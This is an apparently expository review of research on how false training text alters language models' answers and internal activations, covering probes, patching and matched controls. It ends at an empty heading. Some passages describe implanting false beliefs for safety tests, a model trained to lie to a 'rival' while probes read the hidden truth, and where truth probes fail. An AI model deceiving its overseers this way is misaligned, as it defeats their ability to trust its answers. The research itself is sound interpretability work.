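# How false training data changes language models' beliefs and internal representations

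## False training text and what it could change inside a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It learns to do this from enormous collections of documents, mostly from the web, and some of those documents are wrong. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, contrast a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe with a claim on the website InfoWars that DNA contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. A model trained on the open web learns from both pages. Researchers who study false training data want to know whether the InfoWars page changes the model's answers, and whether it changes the internal numbers that produce them.

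False training text is a practical concern because developers keep updating their models with newly collected text that nobody can fully check. Some researchers also plant falsehoods on purpose. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) develop a method for doing this, intended for safety tests. A model that mistakes a test for ordinary use may show how it behaves in ordinary use.

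### From text to weights, and from weights to activations

Training text reaches the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty for a document, called the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

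where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model. After each batch of text the program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Given the words "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Berlin" 0.001. If the training document continues with "Paris", the loss at that position is about 0.1 and the weights barely change. If it continues with "Berlin", the loss is about 6.9, and a much larger update raises the score of "Berlin" and lowers that of "Paris". The same rule applies whether the sentence is true or false, and the size of the update depends on how improbable the next token was.

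Once training stops, the weights stay fixed. When someone enters a sentence, the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model's layers then revise that vector one after another, each drawing on the vectors of the earlier tokens, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vector. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with about three billion weights, has 36 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 360 activations of about two thousand numbers each.

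Training on false text changes a model's weights, and the effects show up in its activations only when the model processes an input. These effects depend on the input, so two models might compute nearly the same activations for a cake recipe but quite different ones for a question about France.

Activations carry some information about truth. Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, an early open assistant model, questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from activations) to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, using only its activations on the question. The probe did best at layer 17, where its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was roughly 65%, which is modest but better than guessing.

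### The phases of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest phase of training. The model starts with random weights and learns grammar, facts and writing styles together by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens. Continued pretraining, which several papers call continual pretraining, trains the pretrained model on new documents with the same loss. Fine-tuning is later, smaller-scale training on a chosen dataset, often questions paired with the desired answers. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

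The labels "pretraining" and "fine-tuning" overlap in practice. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) train a finished assistant on 40,000 generated documents, about 20 million tokens, that all treat a chosen claim as true. They call this synthetic document fine-tuning, but it uses the pretraining loss, and the documents resemble web pages and textbooks.

Training stages differ in how much accurate text competes with a falsehood. In pretraining, a false sentence about France sits among many accurate ones. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) built a continued-pretraining corpus in which every passage concerns one of 52 chosen items, and varied the share of false passages from 10% to 100%. At 100%, nothing in the corpus contradicts the false version, and preferences began to shift visibly after roughly 100,000 tokens. This result shows that a small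 amount of concentrated false text can shift a model's preferences, but not what the same number of false tokens would do if they were scattered through a web-scale corpus.

### Kinds of untrue text

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) creates random errors by replacing the correct answer to a reading question with one drawn from elsewhere in the training set, so "Where was the treaty signed?" might receive the answer "fourteen goals". These wrong answers have no common content, so they don't reinforce any particular false claim. The only consistent pattern in them is that answers follow less reliably from questions. The experiments also include typos and grammatical errors ("a apple"), which make text messy but not false.

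Consistent falsehoods all train a model toward the same wrong answer. For one false claim, Slocum and colleagues use many documents stating that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Churina and colleagues likewise pair each fact with one plausible substitute, such as 78 instead of 79 for the atomic number of gold. Joshi and colleagues make plausibility part of their definition of untruthful text, which covers incorrect information that could mislead a reader but not blatant errors.

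A passage can also mislead when its figures are right. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, study posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had charged 24 people over alleged deliberately lit fires, and the researchers wrote training passages that kept the number but changed the claim to "24 people were arrested for arson." Checking only the number would not catch this change. Models trained on the arrest wording asserted arson arrests in 58.3% of their responses, while models trained on the wording about charges never did.

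Some false text comes with a warning. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. The notices weakened the model's belief only for the most implausible claims. A model can also learn from its training data which labels mark reliable text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) marked statements with one of two meaningless strings. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" uses the string "qwerty" to mark the statement that the alias xyz refers to Cleopatra. Statements with one string agreed with the rest of the training data, while statements with the other contradicted it. In later training, the model learned new statements more readily when they carried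 the reliable string, although the difference was small.

Low-quality text isn't always false. "WOW, LOOK at this cat!!", for example, makes no factual claim. In one experiment, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) defines junk only by length and popularity, as Twitter posts under 30 tokens long with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. A second experiment defines junk by content, including conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims, so it can't separate the effects of falsehood from those of poor quality.

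### Four things that false text could change

Any of this material might alter a model in several ways, and a study that detects one alteration has not thereby detected the rest. Four questions keep them apart:

1. Stored answer: does the model now give or prefer the false answer to the question that the text addressed?
2. Truth direction: do true and false statements in general still separate along the same direction in activation space?
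3. Character: does the model become less honest, or behave differently in some other way, on matters that the text never touched?
4. Overall arrangement: has the layout of its activations across many ordinary inputs moved, compared with another model?

A change in the truth direction can look like a change in how the model internally classifies a single claim. For example, after training on the cake documents, the sentence "cakes bake at 450 °F" might move from the false side of the dividing line to the true side while the line stays where it was. A change in the truth direction would be broader, with true and false statements on many subjects separating less cleanly or along a new axis.

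Sutradhar and Roger report tentative evidence of the broader event. They asked models whether 24 real entities and 24 fictional ones were real or fictional, and compared the probability of "real" for the two groups. Some of the fictional entities were newly invented, such as the Ondari River. The gap between the groups was smaller in models that had undergone synthetic document fine-tuning on a single false fact. However, the test measures outputs rather than internal representations, and the distinction between real and fictional is not quite the same as the distinction between true and false.

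A model's answers can change while the overall arrangement of its internal representations largely holds. When at least 90% of the passages were false, Churina and colleagues' models preferred the false alternative on more than 55% of items. Centered kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, showed drift but no general collapse. This is perhaps to be expected, since the 52 items are a tiny part of what the activations encode.

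A model's answers can also disagree with measurements of truth in its activations. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For claims that contradict basic science this strongly, the activations also kept features that distinguished the implanted claim from genuine knowledge.

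False training text may also change a model's character. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on untruthful answers and tested it on questions factually unrelated to the training set. The share of truthful answers fell from 39% to about 10%. They explain the drop by proposing that pretraining text comes from groups of sources with recognisable habits, which they call personas, and that fine-tuning shifts the model toward the untruthful group. If they are right, such training might leave the truth direction intact, since a model has to separate truthful from untruthful sources before it can imitate the untruthful ones.

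### What "belief" means in these studies

Researchers in this field often describe what a model "believes," and they define belief by how they measure it. Churina and colleagues define beliefs as learned preferences between competing factual alternatives, which they test by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. Sutradhar and Roger say a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer the word "internalize." In their usage, a model has internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to the extent that it sends a traveller to Rome when asked for directions to the tower.

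Belief here is shorthand for a measurable preference for one claim over a competing one, in a model's outputs or activations, and does not imply human-like conviction. Belief comes in degrees. Slocum and colleagues assess what they call belief depth by testing whether the claim carries over to related tasks, whether it survives challenge, and whether the activations for it resemble those for true statements.

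Defining belief as a preference between two options has limits. A model can rank Berlin above Paris yet name neither when it writes freely. A preference under direct questioning also doesn't establish what the model will do when something depends on its answer. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, and on average each model preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons. They then used a fixed rule to choose among eight city cards based only on the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The false capital was chosen just 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. I would not call either measurement the real belief, because they capture different dispositions and a study's conclusion applies to the one it measured.

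### Why a matched control is needed

If we compare a model before and after training on sentences like "The capital of France is Berlin", many of the differences will have nothing to do with the sentences being false. The trained model has seen a lot of short declarative sentences about geography, and it may have forgotten some of what it learned earlier. Training on true sentences like "The capital of France is Paris" would have had much the same side effects.

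A matched control is a model trained on the Paris sentences under otherwise identical conditions. Tian and Rizoiu keep the starting model, the number and position of the rows, the sentence templates, the training schedule and the random seed the same, and change only the capital that the target sentences name. The change from the starting model then splits into two parts. With $A_0$ for the starting model's accuracy on some test, $A_C$ for the truthfully trained model's and $A_P$ for the falsely trained model's,

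$$A_P - A_0 = (A_C - A_0) + (A_P - A_C).$$

Training on true text can also lower a model's scores, so the effect of falsehood is the difference between a falsely trained model and a truthfully trained one. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a falsely trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored 4.39 points below the starting model but only 0.31 below the truthfully trained one, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. When the comparison was repeated with a false claim about the spleen, the falsely trained model scored 8.0 points below the starting model and 0.2 below the truthfully trained one.

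Training on control text can also change a model's conduct. Xing and colleagues measured how readily Llama 3 8B went along with harmful requests, on a scale where higher is worse. Training on posts with junk content raised the score from 61.4 to 84.4, but training on the control posts raised it almost as much, to 83.8. On a questionnaire for psychopathic traits, the control posts for the popularity experiment raised the score from 2.2 to 39.7, and the junk posts raised it to 75.7, so about half of the increase came with the training itself. These controls are also less closely matched than the Paris model. The popular junk posts were short, while the control posts were long and had no engagement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either difference.

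Two models trained on true text will also disagree if their random seeds differ. Tian and Rizoiu therefore train a second model on true text and test whether the model trained on false text differs from the first more than the second does. Comparisons of activations need the same baseline.

Even when the true and false texts are carefully matched, the starting model assigns them different probabilities. It already gives "Paris" a high probability, so the Paris sentences produce little loss and small updates, while the Berlin sentences produce large updates. If the Berlin model's activations then shift more, the reason might be that its text was false, or only that it was unexpected. Separating these explanations would require another model, trained on true statements to which the starting model assigns equally low probability, such as surprising events from after its pretraining data ends.

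## Methods for reading beliefs from outputs and activations

To compare a model trained on false data with its matched control, researchers must take the same measurement on both. Some methods use only the models' answers and the probabilities of those answers. Others use the activations that produce the answers, which are harder to compare because training can change how a model encodes a belief without changing the belief.

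### Questions and answer probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model a question, such as "What is the capital of France?", and record its answer. But the written answer doesn't show how much probability the model gave it. If the probability of "Paris" drops from 0.9 to 0.55, the model will usually still write "Paris", and the researcher will miss a large shift.

The log-likelihood difference picks up such shifts:

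$$D = \log p(\text{true answer}) - \log p(\text{false answer})$$

$D$ is positive when the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and negative when it gives the true answer a lower probability. Suppose the starting model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Berlin" 0.1. Then, using natural logarithms, $D = \log 6 \approx 1.79$. If the model gives 0.2 and 0.5 after training on false sentences, $D = \log 0.4 \approx -0.92$. The odds have gone from 6 to 1 for Paris to 2.5 to 1 for Berlin.

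A control trained on the Paris sentences might give 0.8 and 0.05, or $D \approx +2.77$. The effect of the false sentences is then $-0.92 - 2.77 = -3.69$. This is larger in size than the drop of 2.71 from the starting model, because training on true sentences would have raised $D$.

The difference leaves out every other answer, so probabilities of 0.006 and 0.001 also give +1.79. The raw probabilities are therefore worth reporting too. When an answer has several tokens, its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short one, regardless of which is true.

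When a claim has no single answer word to compare, a researcher can show the model the whole statement and ask whether it is true or false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use a version of this method called P(True) in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They put six solved examples before the question and rescale the probabilities of the two options to add up to one.

### Where in the model an answer forms

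The logit lens takes the model's output layer, which normally converts the last layer's activation into token probabilities, and applies it to an earlier activation, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output layer, and $W_U$ holds the output layer's weights. Computing $D$ from $p_\ell$ at each layer gives a curve. Two falsely trained models might both end on "Berlin", but one might favour it from layer 12 onward while the other favours "Paris" until layer 30. In the second model, the late layers seem to override the answer that the earlier layers still favour. Churina and colleagues tracked the preference between true and false answers across layers and found that it flipped mostly in the late layers, 29 to 36, of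 their models with three billion weights.

The lens works best near the end of the model. Early layers may hold information in a form that only later layers convert into word scores, so a flat curve at layer 10 is weak evidence about what layer 10 contains.

Activation patching tests how an activation affects a model's output. The researcher runs the model on one input, stores an activation, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes a slightly different input. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, two solved examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". In a second version, "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", which made the statement true. They stored every activation from the Toronto version. Then they reran the Chicago version once for each stored activation, swapping in that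 activation and recording $\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$.

Swapping activations raised that number at three places. Activations over the city's name probably encode which city it is. Activations at the end of the prompt encode the answer, since applying the output layer to them directly ranks tokens like "true" and "TRUE" highest. The third group is between these, over the statement's last word and its full stop. Because this group comes after the whole statement and affects the answer, Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that it stores whether the statement is true, and they trained their probes on activations from there.

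Patching can also work between two models. A researcher can run both models on the same sentence, copy an activation from the starting model into the falsely trained one, and check whether the trained model answers "Paris" again. If it does, training altered something at or before that point. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the later layers may also have changed or may no longer use the inserted vector as before. Churina and colleagues report that patching reversed up to 56.8% of the flips in their experiments.

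Unlike patching, which replaces an activation, attention-head ablation removes a component. An attention head is one of many parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens into the current one. To ablate a head, the researcher sets its output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and computes $D$ again. If ablating one head moved $D$ from −0.92 to +0.4, that head would have contributed much of the preference for "Berlin".

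A null result from ablating a head is weaker evidence than a positive one, because other heads may supply the same information. Ablation can also do general damage by giving later layers inputs unlike any in training. Running the same ablation on unrelated facts and on the matched control helps rule this out.

### Linear truth probes

The methods above mostly examine one claim at a time. A truth probe looks for a property that many claims share. The researcher collects statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", runs them through the model, and saves one activation per statement, usually at the last word or the full stop. A linear probe then computes

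$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a threshold and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $w$ is the probe's truth direction. Researchers fit the probe on some of the statements and test it on the others, often on a topic it has not met. They usually report accuracy or AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is almost perfectly reversed.

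Logistic regression, the usual way to find $w$, searches for the boundary that best separates the labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler rule, the mass-mean probe:

$$\theta_{mm} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

A difference-in-means probe's weight vector is the mean activation of true statements minus that of false ones. If activations had only two numbers, with a true mean of (3, 1) and a false mean of (1, 1), the weight vector would be (2, 0), and the second number would not affect the score. After centring on the midpoint (2, 1), a new statement at (2.5, 4) would score $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.73 that the statement is true. Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as dishonesty, are computed from similar differences.

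The mass-mean probe is simpler than logistic regression and has an advantage when another feature, such as topic, lies partly along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its boundary to cancel the interference, which can help it classify the examples, but the tilted direction is no longer the one along which truth varies. When the test statements resemble those used to fit the probe, Marks and Tegmark get the same improvement in classification from the mass-mean probe by correcting its score for the covariance of the activations.

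### The evidence for truth directions

Critics showed that some earlier truth probes failed on sentences containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark therefore built datasets of simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, many with negated versions. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 in three ways.

They began by plotting the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most and uses no truth labels. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. In the 13-billion-weight model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-weight model they separated in the same direction.

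Transfer between topics gave stronger evidence. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes only on comparisons of numbers, and in the two larger models these probes correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words. The two kinds of statements have little in common except that they are true or false, and perhaps that the true ones are more probable text. Negated statements make it possible to distinguish truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.89. Probes fitted to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements.

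In the last test, Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the model's activations over the end of a statement about a Spanish word while the model judged whether the statement was true. They scaled the direction to the distance between the average false statement and the average true one. They scored the intervention's effect from 0, no change, to 1, where the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, a mass-mean probe fitted on cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression on the same data classified the statements about equally well but scored 0.33 and 0.52, so a probe can evidently be accurate without finding the direction the model uses.

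However, a mass-mean direction from probable and improbable text still scored 0.70 and 0.54 on this test, even though it was bad at classifying truth in general. Truth and probability correlate strongly on the plain Spanish statements used in the test, which may explain the result, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. They also note that uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". Even so, the transfer and intervention results are good evidence that larger LLaMA-2 models encode something close to truth along a shared direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one account of how training could produce such a direction.

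### Disputes over what a truth probe measures

Model outputs and probes often disagree, and some researchers have described the mismatch as lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this mismatch in two small, older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time, about the rate of guessing, while a linear probe reached 71.0%. On yes-or-no questions drawn from web searches, the two were almost equally accurate, with 61.8% for the model's answers and 62.5% for the probe.

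Most disagreements arose where the model or the probe was uncertain. The probe's advantage came largely from calibration, meaning that when it assigned an answer a 70% probability, it was right about 70% of the time. CREAK was the only dataset where Liu and colleagues found many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors there. They suspect that a better prompt would change the CREAK result substantially.

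The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while the models were given none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs were more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points. On science questions, GPT-J's probe was 88.6% accurate alone and 90.5% accurate when combined with the model's outputs, so each contained some information that the other lacked. If a model trained on false data asserts a claim that a probe still classifies as false, the model may be concealing what it believes, but it may also be uncertain or produce its answer through a process that the probe doesn't measure.

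Truth directions may also depend on familiar wording. Haller and colleagues altered statements by adding typos, rearranging them into Yoda's word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder for the model to predict. They fitted a new probe on each altered version, so a poor score could not come from reusing a probe fitted on different text. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, and the AUC fell as perplexity rose. On exam questions, it fell about as fast for the questions the model answered correctly as for the full set.

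Haller and colleagues call this a collapse, but its severity varied by model. The standardised slope of AUC against perplexity was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B but only −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. Perplexity doesn't fully explain the effect, since translation lowered the AUC without making the text measurably less predictable. Studies of false training risk making a template familiar to the model by training it on thousands of sentences in that template. A probe may then separate such sentences better than before for reasons unrelated to falsehood. A control trained on true sentences in the same template should reveal this.

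Many early test statements were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, replaced such sentences with falsehoods that the model assigned about the same probability as the truth. They used an earlier probe design, a small neural network rather than a linear probe. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the probe's average accuracy was 0.83 on the original statements and 0.74 on the plausible ones. Accuracy on the plausible statements was 0.77 when the probe was also trained on plausible statements.

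Probes were much less accurate on sentences that the models wrote. Servedio and colleagues asked each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that a model got right about half the time. Average probe accuracy was only about 0.56 to 0.59, depending on the model and layer. Some of that drop is expected, because this method selects questions that the model answers inconsistently. The falsehoods in training experiments, such as 78 for the atomic number of gold, are closer to these plausible statements than to the flying zebra, so the high scores on simple datasets probably overstate how well a probe will work on such falsehoods.

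A truth probe's results also depend on what the researcher counts as "not true". Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, using statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which are neither true nor false. Their baseline probe treated these statements as not true. They then labelled some of them true and refitted the probe on the same activations. Across sixteen models, this flipped 4.8% of the probe's classifications for statements about cities, 12.2% for medical uses of drugs and 40.6% for word definitions. Relabelling statements about familiar fiction, such as SpongeBob's Bikini Bottom, flipped far fewer, at 1.1% for cities, 1.3% for drugs and 8.2% for definitions.

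Dies and colleagues see these flips as a weakness in how models represent truth. They may be right, but invented statements lie close to real ones in activation space, and any linear boundary would have to move a long way to include them. A prompting experiment in an extended version with 21 models gives their view some independent support. When the researchers placed invented statements in the prompt, models frequently stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Whether or not they are right, a study that compares two models must define "not true" the same way for both, or the change of labels will look like a change in the model.

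Sometimes the labels aren't enough to determine what a probe has learned. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which it should report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are always the same in conversations with allies, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either one. This probe's AUC at the final layer was 0.006 on rival conversations, where the trained model always answered falsely. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's near-zero score alone was not evidence that the information had gone. However, the prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may only have found a copy of the input.

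A similar ambiguity affects training on false data. For ordinary facts, what is true and what the training text asserted are nearly always the same, so a probe fitted on them could track either. After a model trains on the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin", that sentence is false but asserted in the training text. If the probe now classifies it as true, the model's representation of the sentence has shifted toward how the model encodes accepted facts.

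### Probe drift and refitting

In a before-and-after study, a researcher would like to fit a probe on the starting model and apply it unchanged to the trained one. But training can alter every layer, and the trained model may encode the same distinction along a different direction. Researchers call this probe drift. Suppose again that activations have only two numbers, that true statements start at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and that the probe reads the first number. Training could then do any of the following:

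- **Change one belief.** The sentence about Berlin moves from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and everything else stays put. The old probe correctly reports the change.
- **Rotate the direction.** All true statements move to (0, 1) and all false ones to (0, −1). The old probe gives every statement a score of zero, although the two groups are as far apart as before.
- **Shift everything.** True statements move to (4, 0) and false ones to (2, 0). The old probe calls everything true, although its AUC is still perfect.

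All three alter how the old probe classifies the Berlin sentence, but the study aims to detect only the change in one belief. Checking the probe on facts that the training did not cover helps to tell the three apart. If the probe still classifies those facts correctly, a new result on the Berlin sentence is more likely to reflect a change in that belief. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) first tests its probe on the starting model. It trains the probe on 1,600 statements in four subject areas, and tests it by fitting it on three areas and scoring it on the fourth. It then applies the same frozen probe to each fine-tuned model and measures drift separately.

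Drift does occur in practice, and rotation explains only part of it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a way to repair the old probe without truth labels. It records activations for the same inputs before and after continued training, then fits an affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift one set onto the other. The map restored the probe's performance in all nine cases, while rotation alone recovered about half of the loss. The map corrects the probe's readings without changing what the model stores. In a study of false beliefs, the map should be fitted on unrelated sentences, because fitting it on the Berlin sentence could cancel the change being studied.

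Another option is to keep the starting model's truth direction but reset the scale. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to play personas from particular eras, and tests whether statements that people of the era believed move toward the model's representation of truth. Fine-tuning rotated the truth direction, so the main analysis fits a new probe on each model. As a check, the study also scores statements along the starting model's direction, using the fine-tuned model's own true and false statements to mark the ends of the scale. In this check, Qwen 3 8B still showed movement toward truth on all 15 personas, with a gap of 0.08 at layer 24. Because the two methods agree, drift is a less likely explanation for the movement.

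Refitting means collecting activations from the trained model and fitting a new probe on them. This solves the problem of a moved direction. In the rotated example above, a new probe would use the second number and separate the groups perfectly. However, the new probe shows only whether some direction in the trained model separates true from false, not whether that direction is the old one.

A refitted probe can also differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to training. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each variant had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations, while a single frozen probe ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On the variant with the largest gap, the refitted and frozen probes both passed the usual validation test, classifying held-out ally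 conversations perfectly, but had AUCs of 0.080 and 0.986 respectively on the same rival conversations.

Freezing a probe isn't always safer than refitting it. When Jayabahu moved a frozen probe to a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit, its AUC fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. He recommends reporting both results. His experiments vary prompts and tasks rather than stages of training, but the same reasoning applies to training, because refitting a probe after training means that both the probe and the activations have changed.

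If the refitting data include "The capital of France is Berlin" with the label "false", the new probe learns to classify that sentence as false and may hide the belief change. The fitting data must therefore exclude the target claims and close paraphrases of them. Even then, a good score shows only that the information is present in the activations. In Jayabahu's fully deceptive Gemma model, adding the perfect probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths he tested.

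The control model trained on true data also needs a probe refitted on the same statements. If its probe direction has rotated as far from the starting model's as the falsely trained model's has, the rotation is a side effect of further training. This comparison requires only the angles between probe directions, not a similarity score for whole layers. Repeating the fits on different samples of statements shows how much those angles vary by chance.

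## Theory and small models trained from scratch

Pretraining text isn't labeled as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a language model should develop a truth direction. The model is trained only to predict the next token, so tracking truth can lower its loss only if the truth of the earlier text helps predict what comes next.

### What the truth of one statement is worth

Suppose that half of the statements in a corpus are true. Someone who knows nothing else is uncertain about the next statement's truth by one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a statement that is true with probability $p$, the uncertainty is the binary entropy:

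$$H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If neighbouring statements agree in truth value 90% of the time, a false statement is followed by another false one with probability 0.9. The uncertainty about the next truth value is then $H_2(0.9) \approx 0.47$ bits, so knowing the current one saves 0.53 bits. If truth values are independent, neighbours agree half the time, $H_2(0.5) = 1$, and knowing the current one saves nothing. If false statements were scattered at random through a corpus, tracking truth would therefore not improve a model's predictions in this way, however many false statements there were.

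Ravfogel and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) use the term "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the idea that true statements tend to occur near other true statements. They looked for this clustering in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 articles in which annotators judged whether each event was real. Among the events that annotators labeled with certainty, about 2.1% were false. In pairs of events from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

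This clustering is slight. Knowing whether one event is labeled false reduces uncertainty about another by only about 0.0003 bits, although many such clues could add up over a long document. The labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so the accurate sentence "the bridge did not collapse" contains an event labeled false. The count is therefore weak evidence about how false claims are distributed.

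### Truthful sources as a group

The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues is one explanation of why falsehoods might cluster. They treat each source, such as the BBC, as an agent with its own beliefs and style. Agents that usually tell the truth resemble one another, perhaps in their formality or in the facts they agree on. A model that recognises this group can guess what a member will write about a topic, even if it has never read that member on that topic. Joshi and colleagues claim that models do this, and that they can do it only if truthful sources in the pretraining data share features.

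Alpaca's drop in truthfulness after fine-tuning on untruthful examples is some evidence that models do this. Fine-tuning on truthful examples had the opposite effect. On held-out questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the share of answers rated truthful rose from 39.0% to 74.4% with an automated judge and from 31.7% to 58.0% with human judges. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia lowered the automated score to 24.4%, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. A quarter of the truthful examples worked as well as the full set, which suggests that the model was using a behavior it had already learned.

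But part of the gain may come from a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition, and "no" is often the correct answer. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 30.7%. The evidence that a general disposition carries over to new questions is therefore stronger for untruthfulness than for truthfulness.

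To test whether the structure of pretraining data matters, the researchers created arithmetic data that they could rearrange. Each operator has two interpretations, and a random draw decides which one counts as true. If "op" means addition, for example, "3 op 2 = 5" is true and "3 op 2 = 1", which treats it as subtraction, is false. Each line of training data names an agent and gives one of its equations. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on these lines from scratch.

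In the version with a truthful persona, agents A and B use the true interpretation of every operator at least 80% of the time, while agents C and D use it at most 20% of the time. In the version without one, each agent is truthful about a different set of operators, so the true answers still appear in the data but no group of agents is consistently truthful across operators. Joshi and colleagues trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the model would answer truthfully, and tested it on the other half. The probe scored higher when the data contained a truthful persona. Without one, its scores varied widely between runs.

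They also had the models complete equations for combinations of agent and operator that were missing from the training data. With a truthful persona, a model gave true answers for an agent that had been truthful about the other three operators and false answers for one that had been untruthful about them. Without a truthful persona, it gave false answers even for the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in the training data used the false interpretation of the missing operator.

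A random draw decides which interpretation is true, so nothing in the equations indicates which one it is. The models learned which agents agree with one another, and would have learned the same thing if the researchers had swapped every "true" and "false". A model could therefore learn to recognise a group of sources that repeat the same falsehoods as easily as a group that tells the truth.

The arithmetic models also appeared to compute both answers before selecting one. For the most truthful agent, probes on the last layer recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false one 79% of the time. For the least truthful agent, the figures were 93% and 96%. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached between 24% and 48%. If larger models work this way, false fine-tuning data could change which answer a model selects while the true answer remains readable in its activations.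 It is very uncertain whether they do, because the toy data explicitly identify the agent and make both answers equally easy to compute.

### Memorising first, separating later

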